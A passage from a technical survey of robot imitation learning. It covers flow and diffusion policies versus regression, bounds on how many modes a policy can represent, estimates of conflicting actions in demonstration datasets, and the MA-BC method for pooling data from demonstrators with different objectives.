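For a fixed observation, a flow policy or a diffusion policy without random intermediate steps is a map G from noise to actions. The *Lipschitz constant* L of G is the smallest number such that moving the noise by a distance d changes the action by at most Ld. If two modes are at least Δ apart, any noise that leads to one is at least Δ/L away from any noise that leads to the other. Noise in the gap between them produces actions that belong to neither mode.

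At the branch, Δ is 2. If L is 4, the gap is at least 0.5 wide. When the gap lies in the middle of the bell curve, about 20 per cent of the noise falls into it, and the policy turns that noise into steering angles between those of the two groups. If L is 20, the share falls to 4 per cent. The perfect network of the previous example has no gap because its map jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, which a smooth network can only approximate.

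Datres and colleagues prove that this applies to any number of modes and dimensions. Let M be the number of modes to which the policy gives a probability above some threshold τ. Then

M ≤ 1 + c L/Δ,

where c depends only on τ and is about 82 when τ is 5 per cent. A gentle map therefore can't put much probability on many distant modes. Let B be the probability of actions outside every mode. They also prove that

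L B ≥ (M − 1)(Δ/2)h,

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with a share τ of its area to the left. For a threshold of 1 per cent, h is about 0.027. If a policy is to cover sixteen modes while producing at most 1 per cent invalid actions, L has to be at least 20 times Δ. Two modes require only 1.3 times.

The researchers estimated L by moving gradually from noise that led to one mode towards noise that led to another and recording the steepest change in the policy's output path. In the two-route and four-route tasks, the flow policy's steepest measured changes were 7.9 and 17.7 times Δ, and almost none of its paths were invalid. In two tasks with sixteen modes, the steepest measured changes were only 1.7 and 2.6 times Δ, and more than half of its paths were invalid.

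The formula accounts for only part of those failures. At 1.7 times Δ, covering sixteen modes requires about 12 per cent of the paths to be invalid, but 59 per cent were. The network's general imprecision may explain much of the rest. Even so, techniques that make networks smoother to stabilise training also limit how sharply the policy can separate its modes. The same bound applies to a CVAE's decoder, with z in place of the noise.

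### Four navigation tasks

All the navigation tasks take place in a unit square. A policy receives one small image of the starting position, obstacles and goals, then outputs all 60 steps of the path at once. Datres and colleagues generated 1,000 demonstrations for each task. The first task has two ways round the obstacles, and the second has two successive left-or-right decisions, which make four routes. The third has sixteen corridors that lead to the same goal, and the last has sixteen goals arranged in a circle. A path succeeds if it hits nothing, ends within 0.1 of the end of a demonstrated route and is at least 80 per cent as long as the average demonstration.

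| Policy | Two routes | Four routes | Sixteen corridors | Sixteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVAE, ordinary penalty | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| CVAE, batch penalty | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Codebook | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Flow matching | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Diffusion | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| CVAE, prior learned by flow matching | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

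The figures are success rates averaged over three training runs. Regression never succeeded, because it output the average of the demonstrated paths. The generative policies' success rates, averaged over the two sixteen-mode tasks, ranged from 0.37 to 0.52. Yet nearly all of these policies completed 94 per cent or more of the sixteen routes at least once. This coverage measure is lenient because it counts a route as covered after one success in 200 attempts, so a policy can cover every route and still hit an obstacle in half of its runs.

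The codebook policy had the highest scores on the sixteen-mode tasks, but its training was unstable, and one of its runs with four routes failed completely. Each codebook also had exactly as many entries as the task had routes, a number that an engineer with a log of human driving would not know.

These tasks are unusually hard for regression, because a policy that chooses the whole path at the start can't drift to one side of an obstacle and then follow the demonstrations there. The tasks also favour generative policies, because every demonstration is valid and any of the routes counts as a success.

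### Which goal, and for how long

In the task with sixteen goals, the best policy reached a goal in 52 per cent of runs, but it chose the goal at random. Someone who wanted one particular goal would get there in only about 3 per cent of runs. Shafiullah and colleagues present their policy's ability to reach different goals in successive runs as an advantage, which it is when the aim is to show the full range of behaviour in the data.

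To choose a goal, the user needs some control over the sample. Hsiao and colleagues built a CVAE whose latent variable is one of a few categories instead of a list of continuous numbers. In the four-target task described earlier, the encoder received each whole demonstration without its label. The user could then set the category by hand, and the arm reached the corresponding target in 98 per cent of trials. With a Gaussian latent variable sampled at random, it reached a target in about half. The categories have no names, so someone has to try each one to learn which target it leads to. If drivers differ in several ways at once, a category might also stand for a combination of destination and style that no user would ask for.

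Goal labels can be combined with a generative policy, as in the version of VQ-BeT that receives future observations as its goal. The goal then determines the destination, and sampling the remaining choices, such as which side of the branch to pass.

Sampling also doesn't keep a policy to one goal over time. Even a perfect generative policy that receives only the current frame behaves like the memoryless clone, which hurried or held back consistently in only one run out of sixteen. Reusing the same noise throughout the run doesn't fix this, because training doesn't ensure that noise that makes the policy hurry at the bridge also makes it hurry at the amber light. ACT's latent variable has the same limitation, because the encoder computes a separate one for each chunk.

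Hsiao and colleagues give each demonstration a single latent category for its entire length. During a rollout, the policy keeps the category it started with. It avoids self-delusion because it doesn't infer its goal from its own past actions, but the category contains no information about what a silent passenger wants.

Some systems undo the benefit of sampling by blending successive plans. GR-VIP's controller does this so that the robot moves smoothly. But if a generative policy plans to pass the branch on the left and then, a tenth of a second later, on the right, an equal blend of the two plans sends the robot straight into it. ACT also predicts a new chunk at every step and averages all the overlapping predictions for the current moment, but this is harmless because ACT doesn't sample.

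A generative policy cannot distinguish a valid alternative from a bad habit. If one driver in twenty cuts the corner outside a school, a policy that represents the data perfectly will cut it in one run out of twenty.

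## How often demonstration datasets contain conflicting actions

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found little support on widely used robot benchmarks for the idea that diffusion and flow policies succeed because they can represent conflicting actions without averaging them. Many researchers accept this explanation, but it holds only if real demonstrations contain many conflicting actions and those conflicts are what makes regression fail.

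### Regression with the same network

Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured generative policies by giving them newer and better networks. To give regression the same network, they set a flow network's noise and time inputs to zero and trained it to output the demonstrated action directly. They compared the two versions on 28 benchmarks, using three network designs for most single-task benchmarks and the pretrained robot model π0 for LIBERO.

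Flow outperformed regression by more than 5 per cent on only a few benchmarks. The table shows success rates on six datasets where the policy received the simulator's state instead of camera images. Each figure is for the method's best network and training checkpoint.

| Task and demonstrators | Regression (%) | Flow (%) | Two-step regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 95 | 98 | 97 |
| Kitchen | 98 | 100 | 100 |
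| Square, mixed skill | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| Transport, skilled | 68 | 88 | 80 |
| Transport, mixed skill | 28 | 52 | 62 |
| Tool-Hang, skilled | 68 | 86 | 92 |

Regression comes within three points of flow on Push-T and Kitchen, two well-known examples of tasks with several modes. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. The Kitchen demonstrations complete their subtasks in different orders. The large gaps are on Tool-Hang, which requires very precise positioning, and Transport, a long task that requires close coordination. Mixing skilled and unskilled operators did not by itself favour flow, since regression did slightly better on Square.

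The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice between flow and regression. Regression's success on Tool-Hang ranged from 40 to 68 per cent across the three networks. With camera images, regression's best result on Transport with skilled demonstrators was 94 per cent and flow's was 84, whereas flow scored higher in the table.

On LIBERO, π0 fine-tuned with squared error succeeded in 90.6 per cent of trials, averaged across four parts of the benchmark, compared with 92.5 per cent for flow. Absolute error did worse, at 85.4 per cent, mainly because of the part with the longest tasks. Datres and colleagues trained their own policies on LIBERO and found that regression succeeded in 93.6 per cent of trials, flow in 92.3 per cent and a CVAE in 97.1 per cent. These gaps are small compared with those on the navigation tasks described earlier, where regression averaged the routes and never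 succeeded.

### Looking for separate clusters of actions

Pan and colleagues also sampled actions from flow policies in situations where the demonstrators clearly had a choice, such as the start of the kitchen task or a position on the T's axis of symmetry in Push-T. The samples formed a single cluster in each case, and in Push-T they all went round the same side of the T.

In another test, the robot executed the average of 64 sampled actions. Averaging would have failed if the samples had split between left and right, but the success rate fell only from 97 to 95 per cent on Push-T, from 99 to 97 on Kitchen and from 80 to 76 on Tool-Hang.

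Both results describe the trained policy, which may have lost modes that were in its data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard diffusion policies can lose demonstrated modes during training even when the data are balanced between them. *PRISM* (2026) notes that Push-T demonstrations split between left and right when the robot starts near the centre of the T's top edge, but mostly go the same way when it starts near the corners. The single cluster on Push-T may therefore come from the policy rather than the data.

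Pan and colleagues also made new demonstrations by running a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang and saving its successful runs. They set the policy's noise to zero so that it always gave the same action for the same observation. With training on the original human data, flow succeeded in 78 per cent of trials and regression in 58 per cent, averaged over the three networks. With training on the new data, flow fell to 72 per cent and regression rose to 64 per cent.

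As Pan and colleagues conclude, conflicting actions can't explain all of flow's lead, because flow still led by 8 points without any. But the lead had been 20 points. Hidden conflict in the human demonstrations may explain the 12-point drop, or a network's movements may be easier for another network to copy than a person's are.

If conflict were the main cause, adding more of it should increase flow's lead. Pan and colleagues created a worse dataset by adding noise to the demonstrating policy and making it pause occasionally. The same observation could then lead to either movement or waiting. With smaller versions of the three networks, flow led regression by 6, 18 and 14 points on this dataset. On the human demonstrations, it led by 8, 18 and 48 points.

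### Two rounds of regression

If flow's advantage on precise tasks doesn't come from representing a distribution, a policy that outputs a single action should be able to match it. Pan and colleagues built one, called the *minimal iterative policy*. Its network π receives an observation, a rough version of the action and a time label. The loss for a demonstrated action a is

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

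where z is bell-curve noise. The first term is ordinary regression, and the second trains the same network to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. To act, the policy makes a first guess â₀ and then refines it without adding noise:

â₀ = π(o, 0, 0), â = π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9).

This policy roughly matched flow while running the network twice per prediction instead of nine times. On Tool-Hang, its success rate averaged 80 per cent. Versions without the noise or without the second step reached 54 per cent, and a version whose first guess was not trained to match the demonstrated action reached 42 per cent.

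The two-step policy always gives the same action for the same observation, but that action need not be the average. If 70 per cent of drivers pass the branch on the right (+1) and 30 per cent on the left (−1), the first guess is the mean, 0.4, and the second step receives 0.36. In training, the noisy copies of the two actions cluster around +0.9 and −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input of 0.36 is far more likely to be a copy of +1 than of −1, so a perfect network would output almost +1. A real network might output something else, because it would have had almost no training on inputs near 0.36.

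The two-step policy's success is therefore weak evidence that its training data contained no conflict. The data from the noise-free flow policy is a better test because it contained no conflict. With the smaller networks, the two-step policy still beat regression on this data for two of the three designs, by 64 to 42 per cent and by 70 to 42 per cent. On the third, it scored 74 per cent and regression scored 76 per cent.

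Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the policies behave in unfamiliar situations. Error on held-out demonstrations did not predict success. With one network on Tool-Hang, taking nine flow steps instead of one raised success from 6 to 68 per cent but reduced held-out error only from 0.093 to 0.089. Regression had the lowest error, 0.084, but succeeded in only 18 per cent of trials.

Pan and colleagues therefore moved the robot slightly off the demonstrated paths and measured how far each policy's action was from the closest weighted combination of the actions recorded in nearby states. Flow and the two-step policy stayed closer than regression did, a property they call *manifold adherence*.

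On this account, the second step pulls a poor first guess back towards plausible actions. Adding noise in training prepares this step for imperfect guesses, much as DART's disturbances prepare a clone for its own errors. Pan and colleagues say they don't know why refinement should keep actions plausible better than well-trained regression does. They also conjecture that manifold adherence is linked to success on precise tasks.

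### Estimating the number of modes

Success rates are only indirect evidence about the data, so Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes from the demonstrations. Just counting clusters among the actions that followed similar states would be misleading, because two drivers half a metre apart may steer differently even if both would steer the same way from the same position.

The estimator therefore models how actions change with the state. For a chosen state, it finds the nearest state in every other demonstration of the same task, keeps those within a set distance, and collects the action chunks that followed. It compresses each chunk to two numbers and fits a mixture of bell curves to the states and actions together. It then uses this fit to calculate the distribution of actions at exactly the chosen state, and counts the peaks, or modes, that hold at least 2.5 per cent of the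 probability. On the navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, it found averages of 2.00, 4.00, 15.92 and 15.97 modes.

The table gives the average number of modes per state in the robot datasets. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Dataset | Chunks of 10 actions | Chunks of 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
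| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

All the simulated benchmarks average close to 1, but an average can hide a choice that comes up in every run. If a drive has 300 frames and drivers disagree only in the 10 frames before a junction, the average is 310/300, or 1.03, the same as LIBERO's figure for the longer chunks. A regression clone could still fail at that junction every time.

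Datres and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity may lie mostly at the start of a run or at branching points, and that small deviations then determine the choice. *MARS Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea by designing a policy that varies its actions at ambiguous decision points and is deterministic elsewhere, which makes training converge faster.

On Meta-World, regression succeeded in 57.7 per cent of trials, flow in 34.1 and a CVAE with a learned prior in 73.5. Flow and the CVAE can both represent several modes, but their success rates differ by almost 40 points on data with an estimated 1.04 modes per state, so something else about the policies or their training must explain most of the difference.

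### Two safe places to grasp

Datres and colleagues designed the tissue-grasping task to have two modes. A surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive area, which could represent a tumour. There was a safe place to grasp on each side of the sensitive area, with 45 demonstrations for each. The policies received the position of the instrument's tip and the state of the gripper. They predicted ten actions at a time and executed two before predicting again.

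Regression failed in all 20 trials, even though it made new predictions after every two actions. Each time, it grasped the sensitive area between the two safe places. Flow succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and used both sides about equally often.

One of the latent-variable policies had collapsed to a single mode during training, so it always approached the same side. It still succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. A policy for this task had to avoid averaging the two strategies, but it didn't need to represent both, because either side was acceptable. If surgeons had chosen the side according to which part of the bowel they needed to move, a policy that always approached the same side would have been useless for half the operations.

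The estimate of 2.27 modes is for chunks of 30 actions. For chunks of ten, the length used to train the policies, it was 1.47, probably because the two approaches look alike over short stretches. The policies could therefore fail completely even when the average was well below 2.

### Conflict that sparse data hide

Each observation in the tissue task has only four numbers, so many of the 90 demonstrations pass through nearly the same observation. A state in Kitchen has 30 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half gives 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and the dataset has only 566 demonstrations. Two demonstrators may therefore disagree about which subtask to do first without producing two frames similar enough to show the conflict. Pan and colleagues think this is probably why their policies showed no separate modes.

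Regression can then fit both demonstrators with little averaging, using a function that changes quickly between one demonstrator's observations and the other's. Pan and colleagues found that, in 1,000 Kitchen runs per method, regression completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow did. Datres and colleagues trained a regression policy for block pushing that used two orders about equally often across runs.

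The mode estimator also needs nearby observations. When Datres and colleagues reduced the maximum distance between states from 0.5 to 0.3, the Kitchen estimate fell to exactly 1.00 for both chunk lengths, probably because hardly any states had neighbours close enough to compare.

Making observations harder to tell apart can make actions conflict again. When Pan and colleagues added noise to the observations in the first step of their two-step policy, its best success rates on Tool-Hang fell from between 80 and 92 per cent across the three networks to between 0 and 13 per cent. They attribute the drop to overlapping observations with different actions, but also report unstable training.

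*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how people record demonstrations. A log omits the other actions the demonstrator might have taken at the same observation. A diffusion policy that perfectly fits such a log reproduces only the one recorded action at each recorded observation, however varied the demonstrator's behaviour was.

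To test this, they created a task with four equally common kinds of valid action and trained three policies on 1,000 recorded actions each. The first dataset had one action for each of 1,000 observations, the second had 10 for each of 100, and the third had 100 for each of 10. The probability that a given kind of action appears among k random recordings is 1 − (3/4)ᵏ, which is 25 per cent for one recording and 94 per cent for ten. The policy trained on single actions produced only one kind at each recorded observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. The policy trained on 100 actions per observation produced all four kinds in equal proportions.

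In a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues queried the demonstrator several times from the same state. With the same number of recorded actions, the resulting policy was closer to the demonstrator's behaviour, succeeded more often, and gave a search procedure better candidates to choose from. Repeated querying requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state or a planning program that can be queried repeatedly, so it can't be done with people driving on real roads.

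Hidden conflict has both a benefit and a drawback when demonstrators have different goals. A regression clone trained on 50 drives may turn properly at the junction instead of heading for the wall, but its direction may depend on whose drive the scene resembles, perhaps because of a parked van or the angle of the sun. This would not count as a failure in Kitchen, where the subtasks can be done in any order, or in Push-T, where the robot can go either way round the block, but it would for a passenger who wanted to go home.

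### Larger datasets

More data can expose the conflict again. When Chew Chia and colleagues increased the dataset in their made-up task to 100,000 actions, still with one per observation, the policy learned from neighbouring observations and produced all four kinds of action. With this much data, a regression policy would presumably average them. Regression's good results with a few hundred demonstrations may not hold for a dataset a hundred times larger, especially one recorded by many operators.

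The estimates for LIBERO and Meta-World exclude conflict between demonstrations with different instructions, because the estimator compares only demonstrations with the same instruction. They don't measure how much conflict a policy would face without instructions, or with instructions that don't specify how fast or how carefully to work.

Measurements on real robots are scarce. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025) counts modes at individual states in three real-robot tasks to compare policies, and finds that its policy matches the demonstrations more closely than an ordinary diffusion policy does. This result doesn't show how often the demonstrations conflict, because a policy can match them closely whether conflicts are common or rare.

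The π0.7 team labels its data to keep different strategies apart, so it evidently regards conflict as a practical problem in large mixed datasets. Pan and colleagues leave the extent of conflict in multi-task data to future research. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large real-robot datasets contain as little conflict as the simulated benchmarks, and how to count modes when the only observations are camera images.

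## Separating demonstrators and pooling the data on which they agree

Even when demonstrators conflict in only a few situations, pooling all their data mixes their behaviour in those situations, while training a separate clone for each demonstrator leaves every clone with a fraction of the data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues analyse both choices for demonstrators who all drive optimally but weigh the same objectives differently, and they propose an intermediate method.

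### When the pooled clone is worse on every objective

In the earlier table of driving styles, fast driving scores 9 on speed and 3 on safety, and cautious driving scores 4 on speed and 9 on safety. Suppose half the log comes from fast drivers and half from cautious ones. A clone that picked one of these styles at random before each trip would average 6.5 on speed and 6 on safety. Balanced driving scores 7 on both, so it dominates the clone, although it dominates neither fast nor cautious driving. The clone's scores can be even lower if it picks a style at random at every step.

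Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that even unlimited data may not help, using an example with three actions and one situation that repeats forever. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and action 2 earns the reverse. Action 3 earns 5/6 on both. One demonstrator always takes action 1, the other always takes action 2, and each supplies half the data. The clone that maximises likelihood copies these frequencies, so it earns an average of 1/2 per step on each objective, which is 1/3 less than action 3 earns.

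With discount factor γ, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the clone falls short of action 3 on each objective by

1/(3(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, that is about 33 out of a possible 100. The clone has the right frequencies after one recorded action from each demonstrator, so more data doesn't change the result.

No demonstrator takes action 3, so separate clones would not learn to take it either. But each clone earns the maximum on one objective, so no policy can beat it on both.

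Pooling is harmless when the demonstrators are optimal for the same weighting. With a weight of exactly two thirds on speed, for example, fast and balanced driving both score 7 overall. If two demonstrators maximise the same weighted sum of objectives, both take optimal actions for that sum in every state, so any mixture of their actions is also optimal, even if the clone chooses afresh at each step. If every weight is positive, no policy can dominate the mixture, because that policy would have a higher weighted sum. The clone may still disappoint a passenger who wanted one style throughout.

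### How much optimal policies have in common

Training a separate clone on each demonstrator's data avoids dominated policies, but the standard guarantee then requires every dataset to grow in proportion to the number of states. Much of that data is redundant if the demonstrators agree in most states.

There is some reason to expect demonstrators to agree. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that two deterministic policies at the ends of one edge of the Pareto front almost always differ in only one state. The exceptions arise when different policies earn exactly the same return, which is common in grid worlds with whole-number rewards. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also cover these cases. They show that if two neighbouring policies differ in several states, changing the first policy's action in one state at a time can turn it into the second, with every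 policy along the way on the front. The proof uses the pooling argument that, because neighbours are optimal for a common weighting, any mixture of their actions is also optimal for it.

This result makes large overlaps plausible but doesn't guarantee them. Fast and cautious drivers are not neighbours, since balanced driving lies between them, and a long series of single-state changes could leave two distant policies agreeing in no state. Neighbours overlap most, but an engineer could usually pool their data safely anyway. For other demonstrators, she has to find the overlap in the data.

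### The MA-BC algorithm

Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC) looks for states in which two demonstrators' logs contain different actions. It pools the data from all the other states, then trains one clone per demonstrator on the pooled data plus that demonstrator's own log. Take a fast driver and a cautious driver:

| Situation | Fast driver's log | Cautious driver's log | Fast clone | Cautious clone |
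|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Zebra crossing | Not visited | Give way | Give way | Give way |
| Narrow bridge | Hurry | Hold back | Hurry | Hold back |
| Amber light | Hurry | Not visited | Hurry | Hurry |

The drivers' choices conflict only at the bridge, so each clone learns from its own driver there and from the pooled logs elsewhere. This lets the fast clone learn to give way at the zebra crossing from the cautious driver's log, which it could not have done if the clones had been trained separately.

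The cautious clone learns the wrong action at the amber light. The cautious driver would have stopped, but the log contains no example of this, so MA-BC finds no disagreement. Once the log includes one such stop, MA-BC removes the amber light from the pool and the cautious clone learns to stop.

With three or more drivers, if even one acts differently from the rest in a state, the data for that state can't be pooled for any of them. If nine drivers hold back at the bridge and one hurries, each of the nine clones has to learn what to do there only from its own driver's data.

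### The error bound and its limits

Let N be the total number of recorded state–action pairs and N_ℓ the number from demonstrator ℓ. Let S be the number of states in which all the demonstrators would act alike, and K the number in which they would not. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no policy beats clone ℓ's expected return by more than ε_ℓ on every objective, where

ε_ℓ = C_ℓ S / (e(1 − γ)² N) + K / (e(1 − γ)² N_ℓ),

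and e is about 2.718.

In a state where all demonstrators agree, the clone acts correctly once any of them has visited that state, so the error from these S states shrinks as the size of the whole dataset, N, grows. In the K disputed states, only data from the demonstrator being cloned is reliable, so the error shrinks as the amount of that data, N_ℓ, grows.

The factor 1/e comes from the chance of missing a state. If a state makes up a share p of the data, N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)ᴺ to the error rate, and this product never exceeds 1/(eN). The factor 1/(1 − γ)² corresponds to the H² of the quadratic bound, with 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon.

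The *overlap coefficient* C_ℓ (the paper's "concentrability coefficient") measures how useful the other demonstrators' data are to clone ℓ. It is the largest ratio, over all agreed states, of the share of time demonstrator ℓ spends in a state to that state's share of the pooled data. C_ℓ is 1 when all the demonstrators divide their time the same way, and it rises to N/N_ℓ if demonstrator ℓ alone visits some agreed state.

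Suppose there are 1,000 states and ten drivers, who each supply 5,000 samples and disagree in 20 of the states. Let γ be 0.9, so that the largest possible return is 10. Training each clone alone gives a bound of about 7.4. With C_ℓ = 1, MA-BC lowers the bound to 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87. If a state where the drivers agree appears in only one driver's data, C_ℓ is 10 for that driver and the bound goes back up to about 7.4.

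The proof compares each clone with its own demonstrator and uses the Pareto front only in the last step. The same calculation would therefore apply to drivers who differ only in habit, and the clone of a clumsy driver would also be clumsy. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, up to constant factors and a ceiling on each term. The bound applies to every method that learns only from the recorded data and returns a separate policy for each demonstrator. Without that last condition, a method could copy one demonstrator well and return the same policy for all of them.

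The hard problem in the proof has a block of states that both demonstrators visit and a private block for each demonstrator. A correct action earns a reward and leads to a fresh state in the same block, while a wrong one ends all reward. Some states are so rare that they probably don't appear in the data, and the learner can only guess what to do in them. The other demonstrator's data can reveal the right actions in the shared block but not in the private one. So when demonstrators spend their time in different states, no way of pooling the data can remove the dependence on C_ℓ in the worst case.

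### Grid worlds and a simulated drone

Three of the experiments use small grid worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In Resource Gathering, an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. In the Slippery Y-Maze, every step in the stem carries a 10 per cent risk of ending the run, and one branch leads to gold and the other to a gem. The data come from two demonstrators who each care about one objective, and the results are averages over 100 trials. In all three worlds, pooled cloning never reached the Pareto front, however much data it received. Separate clones reached it, and MA-BC reached it with less data.

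The pooled clone probably fails in the maze mainly because the demonstrators disagree in the branches. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute the failure to disagreement at the fork, but choosing between gold and gem at random there would still give a return on the front. Runs can start anywhere, and a gold seeker who starts in the gem branch has to go back through the fork, while a gem seeker continues outwards. The pooled clone moves in each direction half the time, so it wanders, and every pass through the fork carries the 10 per cent risk.

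In Deep Sea Treasure, the pooled clone acted at random in every state where the demonstrators had disagreed. The nearest policy on the Pareto front randomised in just one state, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

MA-BC also made temporary errors in the same world. With five runs per demonstrator, the clone of the time-saving demonstrator copied many actions from the treasure seeker. Most were helpful, but those at four places led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 runs each, the time-saving demonstrator had visited three of those places, and MA-BC had corrected the clone's actions there. Randomising the starting positions made the demonstrators' paths overlap more and increased MA-BC's advantage over separate clones, as the bound predicts.

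In continuous problems, two demonstrators never visit exactly the same state, so the algorithm needs a tolerance. The continuous version of MA-BC gives clone ℓ another demonstrator's pair (x′, a′) if demonstrator ℓ has a recorded pair (x, a) with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ and ‖a − a′‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where L is the fastest rate at which demonstrator ℓ's action changes with the state. For example, if a driver's steering changes by at most 10 degrees per metre of sideways position, and another driver's frame is 0.2 metres away, the algorithm accepts it when the steering angles are within 2 degrees of each other.

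Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, using one demonstrator who valued speed and another who saved energy. When data were scarce, a large δ helped the energy-saving clone by letting it borrow more of the other demonstrator's data. Too large a δ increased the error by adding actions that the energy-saving demonstrator would not have taken. The best δ was smaller with a dataset size of 100 than with 40. Unlike in the grid worlds, more data doesn't remove the bias for a fixed δ, because an exact contradiction never appears. This version has no guarantee, and the experiment took L from the demonstrators' true controllers, which an engineer with a log of human driving would not have.

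### When nobody recorded who was driving

If the log doesn't name the demonstrators, MA-BC can still find the disputed states, since they are the ones with more than one recorded action. To group the actions by demonstrator, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each disputed state–action pair and connect two nodes when the same run contains both. If one run includes hurrying over the bridge and hurrying through the amber light, those two actions are linked. Each connected group of nodes is treated as one demonstrator.

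The method adds an error term to the bound proportional to (K − 1)(1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the smallest probability that a single sample links one disputed state to the next. With K = 20 and p = 0.01, this factor is about 7 for 100 samples, which makes the bound useless, but less than 0.001 for 1,000. The method also needs deterministic demonstrators who all act differently from one another in every disputed state. If some of them may act alike in a disputed state, the grouping problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. A single slip can also link two groups and merge them into one demonstrator, as happens if a driver who normally hurries holds back once, at the bridge.

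Clustering methods tolerate some noise. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start by assigning runs to clusters at random. They train a clone on each cluster, move every run to the clone that gives its actions the highest probability, and repeat until no run moves. The procedure always stops, but several groupings may fit equally well. Suppose one hurried trip and one cautious trip cross the bridge, and another of each passes the amber light. If no trip includes both places, the actions don't show which bridge trip belongs with which amber-light trip.

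On four simulated robots, each with data from a half-trained and a fully trained policy, the clusters matched the true policies closely, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task where the policies conflicted only near the start, the score was 0.12. Hu and colleagues explain that a single network could imitate all those policies with little loss, so separating them would have improved training performance very little. This suggests the method may do poorly at the junction, where the conflict lasts only a few frames. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that clustering got worse when runs were hard to tell apart or the assumed number of clusters was wrong.

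Some older guarantees don't apply when demonstrators differ only in their objectives. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) proves that an algorithm can recover every run's label, but the algorithm relies on differences in how the environment responds to actions. It might separate runs from cars with different brakes, but not runs from drivers with different aims in the same car.

On real data, recovering identity is harder still. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, fit each run with a short code that adjusts how a shared network maps states to actions, then test whether the code reveals who acted. It did so perfectly for simulated one-legged robots, but in Formula 1 data from racing conditions not used in training, it identified the driver only 19 per cent of the time, and the six other methods did worse. On a dataset of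 remotely operated robots and on chess games, some of the simpler methods did better. Even perfect identification would not reveal objectives, since racing drivers mostly want the same thing.

### Correcting or discarding demonstrations

Many methods for mixed demonstrators assume that there is one right way to act and treat deviations as mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey) lets training replace each demonstrated action with any other within a radius Δ, and looks for a simple, confident policy that explains the adjusted data. Sagheb and Losey recommend the method for teachers who share an intent. It suits small differences in steering on a bend, but at the fallen branch, with a radius of 1, steering straight ahead is the only action within Δ of both groups' actions.

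In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each demonstrator's skill. They assume that all the demonstrators draw on the same good policy and the same bad one, in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict who produced each state–action pair, then use its predictions to estimate each demonstrator's skill and the probability that each pair is good. They then train the clone in the environment, using this probability as the score to maximise. In their tests, this worked about as well as training on only the good data, even when at most 15 per cent of each demonstrator's data was good.

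The data can't show which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping them fits the data equally well, so an expert has to label at least one example. If the drivers differ in how often they go to the school and to the shops rather than in skill, the model may assign one destination to the good policy and the other to the bad one. The expert's label then determines which destination is kept.

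Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it, and train a small classifier to tell its successful runs from its failed ones. They then discard the demonstrations that look most like failures and retrain. Every original demonstration had succeeded, but some strategies, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, were unreliable when the robot copied them. Filtering raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points.

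Other methods estimate the effect of each demonstration on the clone. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures its influence on predictions for a validation set, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) measures its influence on the expected return in rollouts. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) scores demonstrations by how much information their states and actions carry about each other. This score would tend to penalise a minority of demonstrators with a different goal, because their actions make everyone's actions harder to predict.

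The gains depend heavily on the data. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 300 successful demonstrations per task by operators of varying skill. On a task of placing a nut on a peg, a diffusion policy succeeded in 79.7 per cent of trials when trained on all the demonstrations, 76.5 per cent when trained on the shortest half, and 70.7 per cent when trained on a random half. No selection method did significantly better than using all the data on any of the main tasks. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested deliberately unbalanced mixtures of better and worse strategies, which probably left more for a filter to remove.

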